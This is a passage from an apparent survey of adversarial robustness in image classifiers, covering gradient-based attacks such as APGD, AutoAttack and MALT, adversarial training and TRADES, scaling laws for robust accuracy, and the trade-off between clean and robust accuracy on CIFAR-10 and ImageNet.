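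On another CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Their cross-entropy attack lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before computing the loss made ordinary PGD far more effective.

Rounding can distort a gradient well before the gradient reaches zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies these errors and a loss designed to minimise them, called MIFPE. MIFPE uses the gap between the two highest scores to set the scale, and treats that gap as a constant when computing the gradient.

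Even with exact arithmetic, cross-entropy is an imperfect guide to whether an image is misclassified, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. With ten classes, the predicted label is certainly right if that probability is above 1/2 (a loss below 0.69) and certainly wrong if it is below 1/10 (a loss above 2.30). Between those values, the label also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other nine classes.

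*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. The attack fails on the first version, where the correct class has a probability of 30.25%, its closest rival has 20.24%, and the loss is 1.196. It succeeds on the second, where the correct class has 34.74% and the rival 57.45%, but the loss is lower, at 1.057. An attacker who kept the version with the higher loss would therefore keep the one that is still classified correctly.

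### Losses that compare scores

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed comparing the scores directly. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t, by minimising the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ),

where z are the class scores. The number κ sets how far the target must lead before a larger lead stops counting. With κ = 0, a bare win is enough.

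For an untargeted attack within a fixed budget, PGD can maximise the corresponding margin:

CW(x, y) = maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − zᵧ.

This loss, called m in the two-pixel example, is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Its gradient is the gradient of the rival's score minus that of the correct class's score. Neither term is multiplied by a probability, so high confidence alone does not make the gradient vanish.

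Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions for their attack. Cross-entropy did worst, and the best function's results were three times better. The average gradient of cross-entropy was about one millionth near the original image but about one half at the closest adversarial image, so no single value of c can balance the loss against the size of the perturbation along the whole path between the two images. The classifier's scores are easier to work with because they change almost linearly along that path.

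*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) confirms that the objective matters more than the search procedure here. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image for two small CIFAR-10 networks when its objective used the scores. When it used cross-entropy instead, the attack failed on images where the loss was zero.

The margin still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes that dependence ("logits" is another word for the scores):

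DLR(x, y) = −(zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat photograph with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. After multiplication by 200, it is −(400 − 200)/(400 − 0), which is again −0.5. Any positive factor k appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

−(kzᵧ − k·maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (kz₍₁₎ − kz₍₃₎) = DLR(x, y).

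Adding a constant to every score does not change the loss either, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Since the loss is unchanged at every image, its gradient with respect to the pixels is also unchanged. A developer therefore cannot weaken this attack merely by making the classifier more confident.

The targeted version replaces the rival's score in the numerator with the target's score zₜ, and z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores. If the denominator still used z₍₃₎, the loss would stay at −(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) = −1 while the target was in third place, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

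### APGD chooses its own step size

A fixed step size can also trap the search in an endless cycle. In the two-pixel example, an attack that starts at the original image, (0, 0), with a step size of 5 moves to (5, 5). Both components of the gradient are negative there, so the next step returns the attack to (0, 0).

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a large step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls. The attacker sets only the number of steps. For a run of 100, the rule checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

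- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The last check left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After APGD halves its step size, it returns to the best image found so far. The large early steps explore the permitted range, and the smaller later steps refine the best result. APGD also adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous one.

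In the two-pixel example, halving the step to 2.5 and resuming from (5, 5) breaks the cycle. Without momentum, the search then moves through (2.5, 2.5), (5, 0) and (7.5, −2.5) to (8, −5), where m is +1 and the classifier mislabels the image.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

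| Search | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, fixed step of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss gains four to five points on average and the better step-size rule gains one or two, but results differ widely between models. The margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models, and never more than 5 points better. APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on models with masked gradients, where very large steps worked best.

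### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two different kinds of attack. The counts below, from Melamed and colleagues, are the maximum numbers of forward and backward passes that each of the four attacks needs for one image.

| Attack | Aim | Uses gradients? | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label | Yes | 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Nine wrong labels in turn | Yes | 1,800 |
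| FAB | Nine wrong labels in turn | Yes | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | No | 5,000 |

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which searches for the nearest misclassified image and succeeds if that image lies within the budget. APGD instead aims to increase the loss while staying within the budget. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target class as a flat surface, moves towards it, and then pulls the result back towards the original image. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at every step, which takes too much computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

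Square Attack uses only the classifier's scores. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it helps the attack, for up to 5,000 attempts. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, but it was the best single attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB did not reduce the accuracy, targeted APGD reduced it to 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

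Such different methods are combined because a single attack can fail, as FAB did. Across 49 models, cross-entropy APGD trailed the best single attack by as much as 89 points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. Targeted APGD was the most reliable, trailing by at most 12. An attacker may still have to adapt the attacks to a particular defence. This can mean averaging gradients over many runs of a randomised defence (EOT), or replacing a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation (BPDA).

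Two of the four attacks aim at particular labels because an untargeted search pursues whichever wrong label currently scores highest, and that label may be unable to overtake the correct one within the perturbation budget. Suppose that "dog" trails the correct label, "cat", by 1 point and can gain at most 0.8 on it within the budget, while "truck" trails by 3 but can gain 3.5. The margin loss directs the search towards "dog", where it stops 0.2 short, but a search aimed at "truck" succeeds.

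Croce and Hein found that targeted APGD lowered accuracy more than untargeted APGD in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was usually between 1 and 4 percentage points, but one model's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. Part of the difference may come from extra computation, because the targeted attack ran nine times per image and the untargeted one five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually lowered accuracy more.

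### Choosing better targets

AutoAttack aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, but on ImageNet they are 9 out of 999. MALT, the attack that Melamed and colleagues propose, selects them differently. For each candidate class j it computes

(z_c − z_j) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖,

where c is the class that the classifier currently assigns. The numerator is the gap that the attack has to close, and the denominator is how fast the gap closes as the image changes. In a linear classifier, the ratio is exactly the smallest L2 change that makes class j overtake class c. In the example above, "dog" needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the budget and "truck" needs 3/3.5 = 0.86 times, so MALT would try "truck" first.

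MALT computes this ratio for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and runs targeted APGD on the nine with the best ratios. It needs at most 1,900 passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In two of Melamed and colleagues' ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed but MALT succeeded by targeting classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

| Dataset | Models tested | Extra reduction in robust accuracy | Speed-up |
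|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0 to 0.07 points | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.02 to 0.06 points | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

The main gain is speed, since a reduction of 0.06 points is only three images in a test of 5,000. The results also suggest that, on these models, well-chosen targets make FAB and Square Attack unnecessary. But all nine models came from the RobustBench leaderboard, and their gradients were informative enough for APGD to work well. For a new defence that might mask its gradients, dropping Square Attack would remove the only part of the test that does not depend on gradients.

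### Attacks since MALT

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changed the loss instead of the targets. Their Probability Margin Attack maximises the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. It first optimises only one of the two probabilities, alternating which one between restarts, and then maximises the difference. On 29 leading RobustBench models, they found it consistently stronger than earlier single attacks. It also needed little enough computation to be tested on a million images.

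Liu and colleagues arrived at the same objective in 2026, but argue that maximising the difference directly tends to get the search stuck. Their attack, SDM, first reduces the probability of the correct class. Later stages, each starting from the previous stage's result, reduce the probabilities of lower-ranked classes one after another, which leaves more probability for the most probable wrong class. Liu and colleagues report that SDM is stronger and more computationally efficient than earlier attacks.

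Both attacks use a difference in probabilities, and its gradient vanishes when the correct class has a probability of almost 1. Cross-entropy has the same weakness, but the DLR loss does not. This matters little for most models trained on attacked images, which tend to be less confident, but it makes these attacks risky as the only test of an unfamiliar defence.

The Frank-Wolfe method searches without projection. It uses the current gradient to estimate which permitted image would raise the loss most, then moves part of the way towards that image, so it never leaves the permitted set. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), the plain version of the method lowered accuracy more than PGD did on three types of model and two datasets. The comparison did not include APGD, so it is not evidence that the method improves on AutoAttack.

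None of these attacks has replaced AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as RobustBench's standard tool. Researchers short of computing time more often run a reduced version of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard. Using PGD alone can overestimate robust accuracy by much more. For one CIFAR-10 training method, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

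Such refinements hardly matter against ordinary classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. These models then differed too little to rank usefully, so the comparison used the weaker FGSM and PGD instead.

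## Training the classifier on attacked images

In adversarial training, the training program attacks the current version of the classifier at every step, then adjusts the weights so that the attacked images get their correct labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the idea in 2014 using the one-step FGSM attack. The leading models on RobustBench all depend on some form of it.

### A maximum inside a minimum

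Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues keep that aim but replace each image with its worst permitted version:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The attacker solves the maximization problem, and the trainer solves the minimization problem. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

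If the largest loss within the budget is below 0.69, the correct class always keeps more than half the probability, so no permitted change can alter the label. In practice, training does not guarantee this. PGD does not always find the highest loss, so training may protect only against perturbations that PGD can find. Training also lowers the loss on the training images, and new images may be less well protected.

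To lower the worst-case loss, the trainer needs the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the trainer can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. For example, take a model with one weight w and a loss of wδ, where δ can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 3 the worst δ is 1, and holding it there gives a slope of 1, which is also the slope of |w| at that point.

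The theorem's conditions do not hold in practice, because real networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway and found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

### The training loop and its cost

One step of adversarial training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
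2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run PGD on each image while holding the weights fixed. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower it.
6. Discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

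The program cannot reuse the attacked images, because it made them using weights that have since changed. It needs only one random start per image, because each image gets a new start the next time it comes up in training.

The network also has to be large enough. Even if a straight line can separate two groups of images, a much more complicated boundary may be needed to separate the boxes of permitted variants around them. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks, which learned the digits well in ordinary training, gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

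Most of the computation in this kind of training goes into the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the computation for one training step in forward passes through the network. They attacked the images with 10 steps of PGD and used a loss that compares each attacked image with the original.

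| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the original images, for the attack to use | 1 |
| 10 PGD steps, each with a forward pass and a gradient for the pixels | 20 |
| Output on the original and attacked images | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights, on both sets of images | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |

An ordinary training step takes about 3 units of computation, so adversarial training takes nine times as much. By the same count, the 7-step loop above takes 17 units, nearly six times as much as ordinary training.

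Using FGSM instead of PGD would reduce the computation to 5 units, but it can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 reached 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The network had learned to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. At 4/255, where the loss is closer to linear across the permitted range, the same method reached 61.58% under AutoAttack. Corrected versions of one-step training reach about 42% at 8/255, close to the 44% of Mądry and colleagues' original model under AutoAttack, with less than a third of the computation per step.

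### TRADES and its trade-off weight

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the errors of a classifier under attack into two kinds. Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that are close enough to a decision boundary for some permitted change to make the classifier wrong. In the invented ten-image test near the beginning, the classifier got one unmodified image wrong and six more had an adversarial version, so the natural error of 10% and boundary error of 60% add up to a robust error of 70%.

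The paper's training method, TRADES, has a term in its loss for each kind of error. In the form that most later work uses, the loss for one image is

CE(p(x), y) + β · max_{δ ∈ S} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) measures how far the probabilities q are from p. The cross-entropy term rewards correct labels on unmodified images. The KL term penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the output was correct, and so pushes decision boundaries away from the images. A classifier that gave every image the same probabilities would have a KL term of zero, which is why the loss needs both.

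For the cat photograph used earlier, the probabilities before the attack were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the cross-entropy was 0.41. The attacked scores of 1.4, 1.6 and 0 give probabilities of 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10, so the KL term is 0.15. The total loss is 0.56 with β = 1 and 1.15 with β = 5. With β = 5, keeping the output stable reduces the loss more than making the original prediction more confident.

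A larger β normally lowers clean accuracy and, up to a point, raises robustness. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several values on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%. Earlier work on a different kind of network found that β = 5 worked best, so β needs tuning for each architecture.

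### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images peaks and then declines, even though the training loss continues to fall and clean accuracy stays about the same. Running ordinary training for longer seldom does much harm. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places the peak in robust accuracy immediately after the first reduction in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. After the peak, the network keeps learning to resist attacks on the training images, but what it learns no longer carries over to new ones.

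The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy on attacked held-out images peaks. One widely used recipe is to set aside 1,024 training images, attack them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch, and keep the version of the network that does best. Rice and colleagues used early stopping with the plain adversarial loss, and RobustBench lists their model at 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly above TRADES at 53.08%, though their network was twice as wide. Part of the early progress attributed to better losses may therefore have come from stopping at a better time.

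Other remedies make the training data harder to memorise:

- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with something lower, such as 90%, and spreads the rest over the other classes. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, it raised robust accuracy from 70.52% to 71.07%. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, describe a related method in which the network generates its own soft labels.
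- Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images during training. RobustBench lists a model trained this way at 56.17%, three points above a TRADES model with the same architecture.
- More training images leave less to gain from memorising any one of them. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call large sets of generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far.

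With 50 million generated images, Wu and colleagues dispensed with early stopping altogether and simply tested the last version of each network.

### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Every row comes from the RobustBench leaderboard except the last, which comes from Wu and colleagues, whose model is not listed there.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
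|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a much larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and longer training | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | A large vision transformer and longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

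(The TRADES model used a slightly smaller budget, about 7.9/255.)

The largest gains come from extra training data. The 2019 work on unlabelled photographs used an ordinary classifier to guess their labels, then added them to the original training set. The 2020 model gives a cleaner comparison, because its developers trained the same large architecture with and without extra photographs. Robust accuracy was 65.87% with them and 57.14% without.

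Researchers then found that they could generate the extra images themselves with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in stages. These models learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images, so they required no new photographs. In 2021, adding 100 million generated images gave a mid-sized network a robust accuracy of 63.38%. In 2023, the same architecture reached 67.31% with 20 million images from a newer diffusion model, and its clean accuracy rose from 87.50% to 92.44%. The 2023 network also trained for longer, so the newer diffusion model may not account for all of the improvement.

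A classifier can learn more from a generator trained on 50,000 images than from those images. Most researchers attribute this to the realism of the generated images. Huang and colleagues doubt that realism is the main reason, and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a network trained on generated images represents the information it needs for classification in fewer dimensions.

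Wu and colleagues report 74.97%, which appears to be the highest published figure for a conventionally trained network (one of their tables gives 74.94%). The 75.28% that Bunzel lists is for MeanSparse, a modification of the 2024 model, and it falls to 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse.

Work from 2026 has improved the methods but not beaten the record. Huang and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards the classifier when its internal features for an attacked image resemble a diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. This raised a smaller vision transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and its clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. As a control, they took the features from a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images rather than generate them. On another classifier architecture, adding the term with these features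 lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.62%. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning to generate images rather than from exposure to noise alone.

Gonçalves and colleagues instead insert a small module that scales a network's internal signals up or down. On a small network trained without generated images, the module raised robust accuracy by 9.54 points under 20 steps of PGD (from 49.12% to 58.66%), but by only 3 points under AutoAttack (from 44.28% to 47.28%), which is the better test.

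### What the 2025 record depended on

Wu and colleagues set out to show that vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, can be more robust than WideResNets, the convolutional networks that had held every earlier record in the table. Their experiments provide at least as much evidence about the effects of training data and training time.

They first varied the share of generated images in each batch, using the smaller of their two transformers. To save time, they tested with 40 steps of PGD, so these figures are not comparable with the AutoAttack results.

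| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The transformer did badly even on clean images when it was trained without generated ones. Training it only on generated images gave robust accuracy just 0.2 points below that of the best mixture. Bartoldson and colleagues had similar success with a WideResNet trained only on generated images, which reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

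They then made the network larger and trained it for longer:

| Network | Parameters | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger network takes about 3.3 times as long per training step, so the runs in the two middle rows used roughly equal amounts of computation. Using that computation to train for longer worked slightly better than using it to train a larger network. The record run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, calculated from the reported speed and counting 50,000 images as one pass.

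The transformer itself has a modest advantage. With the same 50 million generated images and the same number of passes, ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% and the best standard WideResNet scored 70.69%. At β = 5, which suits the WideResNet, the lead falls to 0.3 points. But the transformer has a third as many parameters and needs little more than half the computation per image.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered far more for the transformer than for a WideResNet. ViT-B/2 reached 75.06% accuracy on clean images with the standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, and 94.35% with a newer one called Lion. Switching the WideResNet to Lion raised its robust accuracy by 0.1 points. The transformer's sensitivity to the optimiser may help explain why earlier attempts with transformers had disappointing results.

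### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this approach could improve with more computation. They trained more than 200 WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They measured quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where 0 is a perfect match.

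They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For a perfect generator it is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The formula has a term that shrinks as the network grows, a term that shrinks as the data grows, and a constant that no amount of either can remove. To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

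accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

A network with 267 million parameters and 100 million perfect images would have a loss of 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.48 = 0.69, allowing for rounding, and an accuracy of about 74%. With unlimited parameters and images, the loss would fall to the constant, 0.48, and accuracy would be 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 90%.

The small exponents make progress towards that ceiling very slow. Halving the size term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the product of parameters and images, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

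The formula was more useful at ordinary scales, where it indicated that the 2023 record model was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. A larger training run based on the same principles produced the 73.71% in the table.

The 90% figure is less certain. It assumes a perfect generator, and with the constant fitted for one of the best real generators (0.56 instead of 0.48), the same line gives about 84%. A different formula, fitted to more of the runs, has a constant of 0.52 for perfect data, which gives about 87%. All three figures are extrapolated from models below 75%, all of them WideResNets trained with TRADES. A different architecture or loss could change the constant, and Wu and colleagues have already passed the 2024 record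 with a different architecture and poorer generated data.

### When people get the attacked images wrong

Some attacked images may no longer match their labels, which would explain a ceiling below 100%. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified, mostly because of AutoAttack. They asked GPT-4 and three members of the research team to label the attacked versions.

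On average they labelled about 64% of these images correctly. If they would also have labelled correctly the 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. All three did much better on the unmodified versions, so blurry source photographs explain only some of the mistakes.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule excluded 727 images. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network. The rest were too unclear to label. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

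The perturbation budget was meant to preserve an image's content, and this is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 does not always do so on CIFAR-10. It is weaker evidence for a human limit of 90%. The images were perturbed to fool the network, so the study does not measure how well people would classify images perturbed to fool people. The sample was also only three colleagues, and the set of invalid images depends on which model AutoAttack was attacking. The striking agreement between the human estimate and the fitted ceiling could be a coincidence.

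Robust networks also do not necessarily classify images the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

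Each classifier matched an individual person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time. On every picture exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given person, so the average across the four had to be 50% and does not count against them. People could have consistently sided with one classifier, but they did not.

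Seventeen other robust models provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These models share some of the human categories but differ from people much more than people differ among themselves. This result does not contradict the robust accuracies, which measure resistance to small changes around existing photographs. The pictures came from a generator and lay far from any photograph, and that resistance leaves much undetermined about how a classifier treats such images.

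### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an undefended model would achieve. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 models in VanillaBench. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity category, the average shortfall depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | Average shortfall in clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| All robust models against the best undefended model (99.5%) | 12.01 points |
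| Robust models against an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture | 7.59 points |
| Only those with an exact architecture match (41 models) | 7.92 points |
| The ten most robust models against the best undefended model | 5.85 points |

The exact matches come closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and they agree with the original experiment, where Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training on the same network. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, which is a weaker threat, the shortfall against similar architectures averages 3.5 points. The shortfall is larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

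The comparison is not entirely fair even when the architectures match, because many recent robust models were trained on millions of generated images, while the undefended baselines mostly come from older papers and standard code collections. If generated images would also help the baselines, the table understates how much adversarial training lowers those robust models' accuracy on unattacked images.

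Of the defended models in Bunzel's comparison, the one closest to the best undefended model in accuracy on clean images combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and it falls short by 4.27 points. The 2025 transformer, which is not in that comparison, falls short by 3.74 points. By the rough calculation in the discussion of threat models, a defence that lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.74 points and raises it on attacked images by 75 is worthwhile once attacks make up about 5% of inputs.

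### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Bunzel credits Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) with the theoretical argument that robustness must reduce accuracy. The argument uses an artificial task in which every input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. In an illustrative version, the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the 900 weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.1 times the label.

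A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 900 has the right sign 99.87% of the time, because its mean is 0.1 × √900 = 3 standard deviations from zero. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 times the label to −0.1 times the label, and the average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same change can't reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

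Mixing the two kinds of feature does not avoid the problem. Consider inputs whose weak features come from one class while the strong feature indicates the other, and let a be the share of these on which the classifier follows the strong feature. On inputs where both agree, let b be the share on which the classifier goes against both. Without an attack, the features conflict in 5% of cases and the weak ones are right, so

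clean error = 0.05a + 0.95b.

The attack reverses the weak features. They now conflict with the strong feature in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, and in the other 5% both are wrong. Hence

accuracy under attack = 0.95a + 0.05b ≤ 19 × clean error.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data and computation are used to train it, because attacked inputs from one class are indistinguishable from normal inputs from the other.

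Whether photographs are like this depends on how often a permitted change can make an image of one class pass for an image of another. If any two images with different labels differed by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, some classifier could label every image correctly along with everything within 8/255 of it. It would have perfect clean and robust accuracy. The human study suggests that real overlap exists but is limited. The invalid images made up about 7% of the test set, whereas the best models fail on 25%. (They may of course overlook a few that people would also get wrong under a different attack.)

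Even if a good classifier exists, 50,000 photographs may not be enough to find it. The record table fits this explanation well, since extra data raised clean and robust accuracy together. The results of Huang and colleagues also fit it. Their additional loss term raised the accuracy of a WideResNet trained without generated images from 84.62% to 89.18% on clean images and from 55.27% to 57.71% under AutoAttack. Since the network could still improve on both measures at once, it had not yet reached any necessary trade-off between them.

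In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues argue that the usual definition of robustness creates part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They object that adversarial training demands the same output everywhere within the budget, even where the true class probabilities change. A classifier that reproduced those probabilities exactly would therefore count as imperfectly robust. They propose comparing the classifier's output with the true probabilities at the altered image instead.

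The practical benefit was small. RobustBench lists their mid-sized model, trained with a million generated images, at 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy. A 2021 model with the same architecture and the same number of generated images is listed at 87.33% and 60.73%. Their larger model had half a point more clean accuracy than its 2021 counterpart, but almost a point less robust accuracy.

For a fixed network and dataset, many methods still mainly trade accuracy on clean images for accuracy under attack, or the reverse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods for balancing the two on a small CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial weight perturbation scores 81.11% on clean images and 50.09% under AutoAttack, while a 2023 method called SOVR scores 81.90% and 49.40%. Their averages are almost identical, at 65.60% and 65.65%. The paper measures success by this average, which in effect assumes that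 half of all inputs are attacks. Bunzel deliberately reports the two numbers separately, which is more useful for anyone whose classifier mostly receives ordinary photographs.

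## Defences that make gradients uninformative

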